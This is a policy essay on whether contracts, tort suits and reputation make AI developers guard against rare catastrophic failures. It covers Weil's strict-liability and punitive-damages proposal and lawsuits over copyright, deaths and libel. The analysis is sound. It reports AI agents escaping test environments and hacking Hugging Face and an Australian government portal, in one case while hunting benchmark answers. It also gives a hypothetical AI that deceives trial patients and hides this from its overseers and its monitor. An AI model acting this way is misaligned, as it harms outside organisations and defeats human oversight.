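AI developers make some promises to business customers that go beyond the price of the service. Under its standard business terms, excerpted by ConductAtlas, Anthropic indemnifies customers, meaning it covers what they would otherwise have to pay, when an outsider claims that their paid use of its models, or the output of that use, violates intellectual property rights such as copyright. The indemnity also covers claims about the data Anthropic used to train the models.

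This promise protects customers against a risk they already know about. Anthropic's share prospectus discloses a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). A business that reads about such a case will ask what happens if a copyright owner sues it, and a developer that wants to sell to that business has to give a good answer.

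Sellers also reports that the prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, which leave bankruptcy as the only limit on what the developer has to pay. How much this matters for tail failures depends on what the indemnities cover. An indemnity limited to copyright claims would give a developer no reason to prevent an AI agent from destroying a customer's records. If the indemnity instead covered every claim arising from an agent's actions, the developer would be responsible for much of the harm to outsiders, provided those outsiders could successfully sue the customer.

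Anthropic warns investors that "our contractual protections and insurance may be insufficient", as quoted in International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Such protections usually include limits on what customers can claim from a developer, so the warning suggests that Anthropic does not expect these limits to protect it fully from a very large accident.

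### A cap of twelve months' fees

Software companies commonly limit damages to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Suppose a developer uses this limit in a contract worth $1 million a year, and a flaw in its AI agent wipes the customer's records, at a loss of $50 million. The customer recovers $1 million and bears the other $49 million. Contracts of this size are common; PitchBook (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had more than 1,000 customers paying over $1 million a year.

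If the same flaw hit 1,000 such customers at once, they would lose $50 billion between them, and the developer would owe $1 billion. A developer with as much cash as Anthropic could pay the whole $50 billion, so the contract limits the payout to far less than bankruptcy would.

Suppose the flaw has a 1% chance of causing this accident each year, and the developer could halve that chance by spending $200 million a year. The reduction would be worth $250 million a year, but only $5 million would go to the developer, through lower expected damages, and $245 million would go to its customers.

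Informed customers would still get the precaution. Each gains about $245,000 a year from it and would pay up to that much extra for the safer agent. The developer needs to charge each customer only $195,000 more, because its own savings cover the remaining $5 million of the cost. If customers know how careful the developer is, a liability cap therefore changes who bears the loss but not how much care the developer takes. A customer that perceives less than about 80% of the reduction in risk will refuse to pay the extra $195,000, and the developer will skip the precaution unless it fears losing business.

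The developer would take the precaution without raising its prices if the accident would cost it another $39 billion in lost business, and it might well fear a loss that large. That is only about 2% of Anthropic's market value at the close of its first trading day. A company whose value depends on rapid growth could lose more than that if even a small share of its customers left for good. Most of CrowdStrike's customers stayed, but they had bought a product that stops many attacks each year, and AI customers might find it easier to switch.

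### Frequent failures and rare ones

Customers can judge frequent failures well. If one coding agent fails at 4% of its tasks and another at 2%, a company that gives each of them 2,000 tasks will see about 80 failures from the first and 40 from the second. The company can tell that the second is more reliable, so the developer of the first has to improve it or cut its price.

Customers cannot judge rare failures in this way. An AI agent with a 1% yearly chance of destroying its customers' records will usually go decades without doing so, and so will one with a 0.5% chance. Sharing their experience hardly helps customers if the flaw would hit all of them at once. CrowdStrike's customers ran Falcon on millions of computers, but one faulty update crashed them together, and one flaw could similarly affect every copy of an AI model.

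Simultaneous losses also make developers less willing to offer warranties. Suppose a developer covers 1,000 customers, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $50 million. If the accidents are independent, the developer can expect about ten a year and treat the $500 million as a normal business cost. If all the accidents happen together, the average is still $500 million a year, but the developer pays nothing in most years and $50 billion in a bad one. It would need huge reserves to honor the warranties. Developers therefore have the strongest reason to insist on liability caps for failures that hit everyone at once, which are also the failures customers find hardest to judge.

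### What large customers can demand

Optimists can reply that standard terms are only a starting point. A bank or an airline can negotiate a higher liability cap, a right to audit the developer or a promise to release updates in stages. If its own regulator requires it to survive a supplier's failure, it will pass that requirement on to the developer. AI developers may find such demands hard to refuse. Anthropic, for example, says in its prospectus that it depends on a limited number of customers. Smaller customers would benefit too, because a developer that makes its model safer for a bank will usually sell the same model to everyone else.

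This reply is plausible, and audits and staged releases may do more good than higher caps. In the example, raising the cap from one year's fees to five would still leave the customer bearing nine-tenths of its loss. Staged releases could stop a flaw before it reaches most customers.

But Delta is among the largest and best-advised customers, and it still accepted a liability cap worth no more than 2% of its eventual loss, if CrowdStrike's lawyer is right. The US Department of Transportation investigated how Delta had treated its passengers, not how CrowdStrike had tested its update. It closed the case in 2026 after finding that passengers had received prompt refunds and adequate help, so Delta had no penalty to pass on to CrowdStrike. The outage has probably made large customers bargain harder, but they are more likely to demand protection against another faulty update than against a kind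 of failure nobody has seen.

Large customers also bargain only over their own potential losses. If they bore 1% of the harm in the base example, or $20 billion, the $200 million precaution would be worth only $10 million a year to them. Even perfectly informed customers would pay for it only if they bore at least a fifth of the harm.

A contract can sometimes protect people who are not party to it, as the copyright indemnity does. Copyright owners can sue the customer, so the customer makes the developer promise to pay. A bank might likewise ask for a promise covering damage that an AI agent working for the bank does to a hospital's computers, if the hospital would have a good legal claim against the bank. Without such a claim, the bank would have little reason to ask. If the agent escaped while the developer was still testing it, no customer would be involved, and the hospital could seek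 compensation only from the developer.

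## Courts: suits against AI developers and Weil's proposal on punitive damages

To get compensation from the developer, the hospital would have to rely on tort law. Weil explains in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), that torts are civil wrongs other than breach of contract, so the hospital would not need to have bought anything. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung note in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that American companies owe a duty of reasonable care to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk. They think it plausible that existing law would make an AI company pay if, for example, its researchers asked a model to write a computer worm, which then escaped the test environment and damaged millions of machines.

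Optimists expect the threat of such suits to raise q, the chance that owners have to pay for the harm. The main suits against AI developers so far concern copyright, deaths and defamation.

### Settlements and pending suits

Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports that a federal judge gave final approval in July 2026 to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with a group of authors, the largest known settlement of an American copyright case. The authors sued in 2024. In 2025 a judge ruled that training the Claude models on their books was legal but keeping a library of more than 7 million pirated books was not. HotHardware's *Judge Approves Historic $1.5 Billion Anthropic AI Copyright Settlement* puts the payment at $3,000 to $3,100 for each of more than 480,000 titles. Some authors and publishers opted out and are suing separately.

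If Anthropic could have bought each book for $30, it paid about a hundred times as much by settling, which gives other developers a strong reason to buy their books. But damages at trial could have reached hundreds of billions of dollars, and the authors settled for less than 1% of that. Victims have a reason to accept less because such a large claim is hard to collect.

OpenAI faces a growing number of suits over deaths linked to ChatGPT. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued in 2025, alleging that the chatbot encouraged him. OpenAI denied this and blamed his "misuse" of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Other suits concern homicides. One alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a Connecticut man to kill his mother. Another, by the widow of a man who died in a mass shooting at Florida State University, alleges that the chatbot enabled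 the attack.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs sued OpenAI in a single week of October 2026. Three private suits filed that month allege negligence and defective products, among other wrongs, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). One of them concerns a 15-year-old who died by suicide. Later that month, the parents of Wan Bowen, a woman with epilepsy who died while tapering off her medication, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had written her a day-by-day schedule for stopping it. No court has yet ruled on their claims, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*.

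Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, is suing Google over the AI-written summaries at the top of its search results. The company alleges that the summaries falsely said the state's attorney general was suing it. *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, covers the case. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract because of what Google showed. Wolf River says it lost $24.7 million in 2024, and it later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. Ten months after it sued, the only issue decided was which court would hear the case. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to a Minnesota state court because Google had missed the 30-day deadline for moving it to federal court.

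*Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) counts nine American libel suits over AI output by June 2026. A Georgia court dismissed a radio host's suit against OpenAI, partly because the journalist who received the false claim had not believed it (Bensinger, *Si la IA difama a alguien, ¿quién es el responsable?*). In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google proceed. *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) points out that Delaware requires only that the alleged facts be conceivable at this stage, so the ruling is little indication of who will win.

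### Which harms suit the courts

These cases have features that a tail failure would probably lack.

| Harm | Frequent? | Traceable? | Payable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pirated books | Yes, more than 480,000 titles | Yes, Anthropic kept the files | Yes, $1.5 billion |
| Deaths linked to ChatGPT | Rare for any one user, but similar claims recur | Partly: chat logs record what the model wrote, but not whether it caused the death | Yes, for individual deaths |
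| False statements about Wolf River | Yes, the summaries appeared in repeated searches | Largely: customers explained why they had cancelled | Yes, even at $210 million |

The authors, Wolf River and the murder victims' families were all third parties, so the law does give such parties a way to seek payment. A developer also learns from repeated claims how often its products do harm and roughly what each case will cost. It needs much less imagination to prepare for the next such suit than for a disaster that has never happened.

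There is less evidence that suits have made the products safer. The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, but it doesn't govern how Claude behaves. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model that allegedly advised Wan, from the consumer version of ChatGPT in February 2026 and says its newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent help. The removal came after the Raine suit and eight months before the Wan suit. The earlier litigation may have contributed, but developers also retire models for other reasons.

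In another case, the Canadian musician Ashley MacIsaac lost a concert after a Google summary falsely called him a sex offender. Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation* reports that the summary no longer appears. Two months before he sued, Google had said that it uses such errors to improve its systems, so it may have acted because of the publicity or because it wanted accurate results.

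### Why tail failures are harder

Negligence is easy to argue if a developer's researchers ran a worm on a badly sealed network, but much harder if a model behaves in a way that no known test would have caught. The developer also holds the evidence. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter liability, calls proof of negligence an "impossible burden" when only a few developers can see how they designed, trained and tested their models.

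Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that negligence liability could discourage a developer from investigating its own risks, because plaintiffs might use the resulting records against it. They suggest that legislatures could require such investigations or treat them as evidence that the developer was careful.

Victims also have to connect the developer's conduct to their loss. Someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that the thief used an AI model, let alone which one. If they do find out, the developer can blame the thief. American courts tend not to hold a company liable when a third party misuses its product in a way the company could not have foreseen. AI developers' public warnings weaken that defence, since a company that has warned about AI-assisted bioterrorism can hardly call it unforeseeable. But foreseeability is a flexible idea, and states have reached different conclusions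 about whether gun manufacturers are liable for mass shootings.

Customers also make it harder to assign responsibility for an accident. The company that fine-tuned a model, the one that gave it access to a database and the employee who wrote its instructions may all have contributed. The Future of Life Institute says that developers use contracts to shift responsibility onto smaller companies, which have little ability to test or fix the underlying model.

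Courts are also slow. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a final judgment can come years or even decades after a claim, and that the parties settle most viable claims before judgment, so few cases set precedents. A company that uses a discount rate of 8% a year values a dollar of damages due in ten years at 46 cents, unless the court adds interest. The developer will also have released many new models by then.

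Judges sometimes limit damages for very large harms because they consider enormous liability unfair. Even if they don't, a company can't pay more than it has, as Shavell's model showed.

The base example shows how these obstacles add up. Suppose that after a $2 trillion accident, victims have an 80% chance of tracing the harm to the developer. If they do, they have a 75% chance of persuading the court that it was foreseeable, and then a 50% chance of proving negligence. The chance that the owners have to pay is

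q = 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.3

Owners who can lose $1 trillion then gain

0.0005 × 0.3 × $1 trillion = $150 million a year

from a precaution that costs $200 million, so they skip it. They would take it only if escaping damages would still cost them about $143 billion in lost business.

The textbook remedy is to increase the damages when a defendant loses, to make up for the cases in which it escapes paying. With a 30% chance of paying, the award would have to be $2 trillion divided by 0.3, or about $6.7 trillion. But the owners can lose only $1 trillion, so the larger award would make no difference to them.

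### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Weil's proposal tries to solve this problem by making developers pay before a catastrophe happens. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024), a reply to van der Merwe and his co-authors, sets out this proposal, which combines strict liability, compulsory insurance and an unusual kind of punitive damages (damages on top of compensation). According to a Harvard College announcement (2026), Weil planned to present the same framework in a talk in February 2026.

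Strict liability would remove the need to prove negligence. The law already applies it to a few activities that remain dangerous even when people are careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of keeping a pet tiger and blasting with dynamite.

In the example above, removing the 50% chance that plaintiffs fail to prove negligence raises q from 0.3 to 0.6. The precaution is then worth $300 million a year to owners who can lose $1 trillion, so they take it. It is worth $39 million a year to owners who can lose only $130 billion, so they still skip it.

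Weil also expects strict liability to encourage research. A negligence rule requires developers to follow well-established safety practices, but nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe. Under strict liability, a developer has to pay for an accident even if it followed those practices, so it gains by discovering precautions that no court would have thought to require. Shavell's result that negligence works better for firms with limited assets depends on courts knowing what efficient care is, which Weil doubts.

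Courts may be reluctant to make this change themselves. Van der Merwe and colleagues say judges rarely add activities to the list of abnormally dangerous ones, and usually don't hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a dangerous object that has left its control. Product liability law might help victims, but it is often closer to negligence than people assume, and courts have mostly declined to treat software as a product unless it is part of a physical one.

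Under the insurance requirement, a developer would need more cover as its models gained more dangerous capabilities. It could release a model only if an insurer sold it an affordable policy or its investors supplied enough capital to do without one. This would give a more cautious decision-maker a say in the release and make the developer start paying for the risk as soon as it released the model. Weil also intends the requirement to counter disaster myopia.

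Insurance would not replace liability, because a developer that never has to pay victims has little to insure. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance alone will not make companies bear the costs they impose.

### Punitive damages for near misses

The third part of the proposal concerns harms too large to insure. A court cannot collect damages for these harms afterwards, so Weil would have courts award punitive damages for the risk when the same kind of system causes a smaller accident that the developer can pay for.

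Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It struggles to recruit patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its human overseers and from another AI system that monitors it. The drug makes the patients very ill, and they sue. The harm is limited, but the people who deployed the system probably could not have known it would be. A similar system might have hidden its behaviour until it could do far more damage.

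Suppose 100 patients each suffer $100,000 of harm. Ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe, with an average harm of $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is

0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Divided among the patients, this comes to $20 million each in punitive damages, on top of $100,000 each in compensation. The developer pays $2.01 billion in total instead of $10 million.

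Weil acknowledges two obstacles in existing law. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, which victims of an AI accident could rarely prove. Courts are also reluctant to award punitive damages that are a high multiple of the compensation, and the multiple here is 200. Weil thinks state courts have the power to change both rules, but he prefers legislation because developers would then know what to expect before the first accident.

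How well this works depends on how likely a small accident is. The $2 billion award matches the expected harm only if a small accident is certain to happen. If the chance is 10%, the developer expects to pay $200 million, and the award would have to be $20 billion to match the expected harm.

The next table applies this to the base example, in which the expected harm from the catastrophe is also $2 billion a year. It assumes that the $200 million precaution halves the chance of both the small accident and the catastrophe, and that courts always make the full award. It leaves out damages for the catastrophe itself.

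| Yearly chance of a small accident | Award needed | Yearly value of the precaution to owners who can lose $130 billion | Yearly value to owners who can lose $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 10% | $20 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1% | $200 billion | $650 million | $1 billion |
| 0.1% | $2 trillion | $65 million | $500 million |

Owners who could lose only $130 billion value the precaution at $65 million at most without Weil's rule. Under the rule, they buy it if the yearly chance of a small accident is above about 0.3%, three times the chance of the catastrophe. If small accidents are no more common than catastrophes, the award is as hard to collect as damages for the catastrophe would be, and the rule doesn't change these owners' decision.

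Weil accepts that developers may still take too much risk if they are confident that a small accident will not expose them. He sees no strong reason to expect that, though he has no data on how often a small accident would give warning of a dangerous AI system.

### Preventing small accidents without preventing large ones

A developer might also respond by preventing only the small accidents. Suppose a small accident has a 10% chance of happening each year and would lead to a $20 billion award. A filter that stops AI agents from recruiting patients costs $50 million a year and halves that chance, but does nothing about deception in general. The developer saves $1 billion a year in expected damages. Society gains only $500,000 a year, because the patients' expected losses were $1 million a year and the catastrophe remains as likely as before. Society may even be worse off, since the filter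 hides a warning sign.

The trick would fail if juries adjusted the award for the filter. Small accidents would be half as common, but each would carry an award of $40 billion, so the expected damages would stay at $2 billion. To make that adjustment, however, a jury would have to know how the filter had changed both risks.

Weil would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the small accident would also have made the catastrophe less likely or less harmful. A better monitor for catching an agent that deceives its overseers would probably pass this test, but the recruitment filter would not.

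A simple version would reduce the award in proportion to the precaution's effect on the catastrophe. Suppose the cheapest way to halve the chance of a small accident lowers the chance of the catastrophe by only a tenth, from 0.10% to 0.09%. That is a fifth of the reduction that halving it would bring, so the court awards $4 billion instead of $20 billion. Halving the small accidents now saves the developer $200 million a year, which equals what society gains from the lower chance of catastrophe.

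The condition removes the reward for hiding warning signs. But if no precaution against small accidents makes the catastrophe less likely, the award falls to zero and the developer has no added reason to prevent the catastrophe. That would be a serious problem if the worst systems behaved well until they could do great damage, because everyday accidents would then have little in common with the catastrophe.

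### Can juries estimate the risk?

The patients' awards depend on a probability that nobody can measure. If the jury put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02% instead of 0.2%, each patient would get $2 million in punitive damages, and at 2% each would get $200 million. Jurors who have just heard how an AI system deceived sick people may find a catastrophe easy to imagine, while the developer's experts will tell them the idea is absurd.

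Weil calls this a formidable challenge but says every policy for reducing AI risk faces it. A regulator who requires a precaution that costs $200 million is also assuming, at least implicitly, that it prevents more than $200 million of harm. The jury decides later, after a failure has revealed something about the system, and can hear experts from both sides.

The reply is partly right. Errors in individual cases also matter less when they average out. If half of juries put the chance at 0.02% and half at 0.38%, the average is still 0.2%, and a developer that can pay the larger award has the right incentive. If juries err in the same direction, the incentive will be too weak or too strong. Expert testimony may not correct such an error because many leading researchers have close professional and social ties to the developers, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out.

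### Tort law and regulation

Van der Merwe, a researcher at GovAI, and his co-authors agree that tort law can make developers more careful. It can adapt to a new technology case by case, and courts spread across many states are harder for an industry to influence than one agency. But they would probably choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one.

Shavell argued that a safety rule works even when a company could not pay for the harm. A rule also guards against the winner's curse, because it binds even the developer that most underestimates the danger.

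Weil replies that regulators don't know which rules to write, because they understand frontier models less well than the developers do and have to decide before anything has gone wrong. They can enforce known precautions but have few ways to make companies look for new ones. He does not think any set of rules could guarantee the safety of very capable systems, short of a global ban on developing them.

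This dispute is partly about who knows which precautions are effective. If regulators can identify one that clearly works, requiring it is simpler than waiting for a suit, but liability gives developers a reason to search for precautions that only they can find. The two sides also overlap, because Weil wants legislatures to set the liability rules and to forbid releases without enough insurance or capital. He calls that part of his plan "a bit of a hybrid".

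Another disagreement is about how liability affects innovation. Suppose an AI system would earn its developer $1.5 billion a year, give outsiders $3 billion of benefits and cause $2 billion of expected harm. Society would gain $2.5 billion, but a developer that has to pay for all the harm will not release the system. Van der Merwe and colleagues think strict liability is more likely than negligence to stop such projects. Ramakrishnan, one of those colleagues, argues in a later article that negligence takes better account of the benefits to outsiders. Weil would instead subsidise the benefits through grants, prizes or tax credits and still charge developers for the harm. That works in theory, but in practice someone has to measure the benefits and pay the subsidy.

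Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could also leave potential victims worse off. Many people already have insurance that pays if they are injured, whoever is at fault. If AI developers have to insure against the same injuries, customers end up paying for overlapping cover, and they lose overall if this extra cost exceeds the value of the added safety. The objection is weaker for an uninsurable catastrophe, because there is little existing cover to duplicate. It supports the view of Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, that different AI harms need different liability rules.

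Some harms are beyond the reach of all these rules. In Weil's example, Meta publishes a model that helps Chinese developers catch up, and OpenAI, hurrying to stay ahead, releases a system that causes harm. No court would make Meta pay, although its decision made the accident more likely. Tort law therefore does little about the competitive pressure one developer puts on another. It also works poorly against election interference, foreign companies that ignore American judgments, and thefts by state hackers that a company cannot realistically prevent.

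### Dean Ball's doubts and his concession

Dean Ball is much more sceptical of tort law in general. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he compares it to a casino in which only the luckiest win large settlements, and he fears it could end the rapid growth of the American software industry. Software companies have so far avoided most tort claims by disclaiming liability in their contracts, but he thinks courts may soon stop allowing this for AI.

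Ball suggests that AI systems could negotiate a contract for each business use of an AI agent. A florist might get generous compensation terms, while a hospital might get stricter ones because its work is riskier. The contracts could also cover harm to bystanders, and developers that joined the system would be immune from tort claims. This could give business customers faster and more predictable compensation than suing. But bystanders would lose their right to sue the developer and would have to rely on terms that others had negotiated, unless lawmakers set minimum standards, which Ball would allow.

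Ball says his system would be a poor fit for a catastrophe such as an accidental pandemic caused by a drug company's research with an AI scientist. He also thinks that "liability alone only weakly incentivizes companies to mitigate against these tail risks", because managers tend to ignore such extreme costs. For these risks he would consider technical standards or a collective insurance scheme.

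Ball tends to trust contracts and distrust courts, but he does not expect either to prevent catastrophes. Weil worries mainly that a company cannot pay for a catastrophe, while Ball worries that its managers will not think about one. If Ball is right, larger damages will have little effect, and someone who does think about catastrophes, such as an insurer or a regulator, must be able to stop or delay a release.

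### Liability laws and bills

Laws enacted in 2025 created new rights to sue over alleged AI-related harm, and further bills were pending in January 2026 (Ryan, Vance and Boley, 2026, *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk*). An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have made developers liable under a standard short of strict liability. Ball writes that it came "within an inch of becoming law" and that the European Union has retreated from a plan for AI liability.

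The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for states published in July 2026, is the proposal closest to the subject of rare catastrophic failures. It would treat frontier developers' work as an ultra-hazardous activity and make them strictly liable for catastrophic harm caused by their models. To adopt Weil's whole scheme, a state would also have to require insurance and let juries award punitive damages for small accidents without proof of malice or recklessness.

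## Reputation: the 2026 intrusions by AI agents under test

An accident may hurt a developer even if it pays no damages in court. Optimists expect customers to leave a company known for dangerous failures, researchers to quit, investors to stay away and politicians to turn against it, which gives the company a reason to prevent such failures. Economists use the term "reputational penalty" (R in the earlier comparison) for the business or share value a firm loses after a failure, beyond fines, damages and repair costs.

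Anthropic's founding is an example of the effect on staff. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that its founders had worked at OpenAI and worried that it was not on a path to develop AI safely. OpenAI lost those researchers and gained a rival that was worth about $1.76 trillion five years later. But they left over what they feared OpenAI would do, so this is only weak evidence of how people respond to an accident.

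Trout reports that a firm's reputation can often make up for what customers don't know about the safety of its products. The effect weakens as more firms compete and their products become more alike. But that research is about harm to customers, and a rare catastrophic failure would mostly harm other people.

### What polluters and fraudsters lose

The best evidence on harm to outsiders comes from pollution. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) compared polluting companies' stock market losses with their legal penalties, and counted any loss the penalties could not explain as reputational. According to Mirova's research summary of the same title, the study covered 478 violations from 1980 to 2000 and had figures for fines in 148 cases. It measured how far each company's shares moved in the two days around the first press report, after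 allowing for movements in the whole market.

Suppose a company worth $1 billion loses 1.5% of its value, or $15 million, when a newspaper reports that the company has poisoned a river. If investors expect $14 million in fines and cleanup costs, only the remaining $1 million can be attributed to reputation.

Share prices fell by an average of 1.69% on the first reports of allegations and 1.58% on announcements of formal charges. Where figures existed, fines or damage awards averaged $13.2 million, and cleanup or compliance cost an average of $93.6 million. Legal penalties averaged 2.26% of a company's market value, more than the average share loss of 0.62%. When Karpoff and his co-authors left out cases that the press first reported at settlement, reputation accounted for about a fifth of the loss, but they could not statistically distinguish that fraction from zero. Companies that later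 paid larger fines lost more, but the type of harm made no clear difference.

The sample ends before social media, which might have made the public less forgiving. But *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the study with newer data and again found no significant reputational penalty on average. Share prices fell less than in the earlier period, even though legal penalties had risen.

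Fraud has a very different effect. Mirova cites earlier work by the same researchers in which lost reputation made up over 90% of the penalty companies bore for fraud. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, a study of companies that misreported their finances, put the reputational loss at more than 7.5 times the legal penalty.

The difference probably comes from who gets hurt. A customer who catches a supplier cheating expects it to cheat again, so the customer demands better terms or leaves. Investors who can't trust a company's accounts will pay less for its shares. But when a steel mill pollutes a river, the people who live downstream usually don't buy its steel, and the mill's customers get the same steel as before.

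An AI agent that breaks into a stranger's network falls between these cases. The victim may not be a customer, but customers run similar agents on their own networks. A bank that reads about the intrusion has reason to wonder what the agent would do with access to the bank's accounts. The reputational penalty for an AI intrusion could therefore be much larger than the one for pollution, and the incidents of 2026 are a first chance to check.

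### Who was harmed and who found out

The most serious known case involved Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Monroy (2026), in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had left a test environment and compromised Hugging Face's systems. The models were looking for the answers to a benchmark, a standard test of what a model can do.

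OpenAI's later technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face, the victim, announced it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, about a week after the attack ended.

Hugging Face then had to work out what the agents had done. *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that commercial AI tools refused to help because they could not distinguish an investigation from an attack. The company instead used an open model on its own computers to review more than 17,000 actions.

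In Australia, OpenAI detected an intrusion that the affected agency had missed. Early on 19 June local time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. It emailed the agency on 10 September, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's security team first saw the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

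The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not public. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, and ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the portal did not hold individual private or financial data. OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts". By the time Australia made the breach public in late September, about 14 weeks had passed.

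Other developers had similar incidents. Anthropic checked its records after OpenAI's admission, and Anadolu Agency reported in July that Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. One model's malicious software ran on 15 systems. The Ukrainian report *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (bzh.life, 2026) says Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems during a security test in May. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

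A company's reputation suffers only from failures that people hear about. Australia's government might never have learned of the intrusion if OpenAI had not reviewed its records. A developer that expects to lose customers over each incident it reports has a reason not to look for more. This resembles the worry that plaintiffs will use a company's own safety investigations against it.

But hiding an incident is risky because the victim may trace it later, as Hugging Face might have. Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, complained about the delay and the use of email to give notice, as well as the intrusion itself. If governments and customers punish slow disclosure more than the original mistake, developers benefit from looking for incidents early and reporting them quickly.

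### What followed

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. Axios reported that the pause in one kind of training lasted two weeks. In September another research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it restarted on 1 October, after teams of agents had tried to break out of its test environments and it had fixed the weaknesses they found. The tests also exposed a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much other software uses, so outsiders also benefited.

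OpenAI also delayed its newest model over safety concerns (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, identified the model as GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. In internal tests, it had not reliably stayed within the limits set for it. Anthropic wrote in August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

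The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, according to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*, so it should not count as a penalty for that incident. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that the agency has not said whether it has found any violations.

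Australia's response is easier to connect to an intrusion. The government set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether anyone had committed a crime. Information Age reports that the incident also strengthened the government's case for a dedicated AI safety law in 2027. Such a law could cost OpenAI more than losing one government customer, though it would also apply to OpenAI's rivals.

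Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power to build better defences, and for full records of what the agents had done. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request when Jacobs wrote. In early August Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, described the talks as good, according to the Russian report *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026). He said that Hugging Face, with about 200 employees, had neither the means nor the wish to fight a long lawsuit against a leading AI developer.

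His remark shows how reputation can matter to a victim that won't sue. Delangue's bargaining power came mainly from publicity and from OpenAI's wish to look responsible. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that by the end of September OpenAI nonetheless faced a lawsuit asking a court to stop its agents from hacking again, and that OpenAI called the suit meritless.

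### Sales and valuations after the intrusions

Neither company's business shrank. The table gives the latest figures, which vary widely in reliability. Anthropic's September and October figures come from its regulatory filings, as cited in Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. Reuters attributed the July figure to a single unnamed source. OpenAI's September revenue figure comes from unnamed sources quoted by Axios, and its valuation comes from a Bloomberg report about a funding round that OpenAI was still seeking.

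| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's yearly revenue at the current rate | Over $65 billion (end of July) | $81 billion (end of October) |
| Anthropic's customers worth at least $100,000 a year | About 1,500 (2025) | More than 11,900 (end of September) |
| OpenAI's annual recurring revenue | Over $40 billion (reported in August) | Nearly $70 billion (reported in September) |
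| OpenAI's valuation | $852 billion (March) | About $1.4 trillion (sought in September) |

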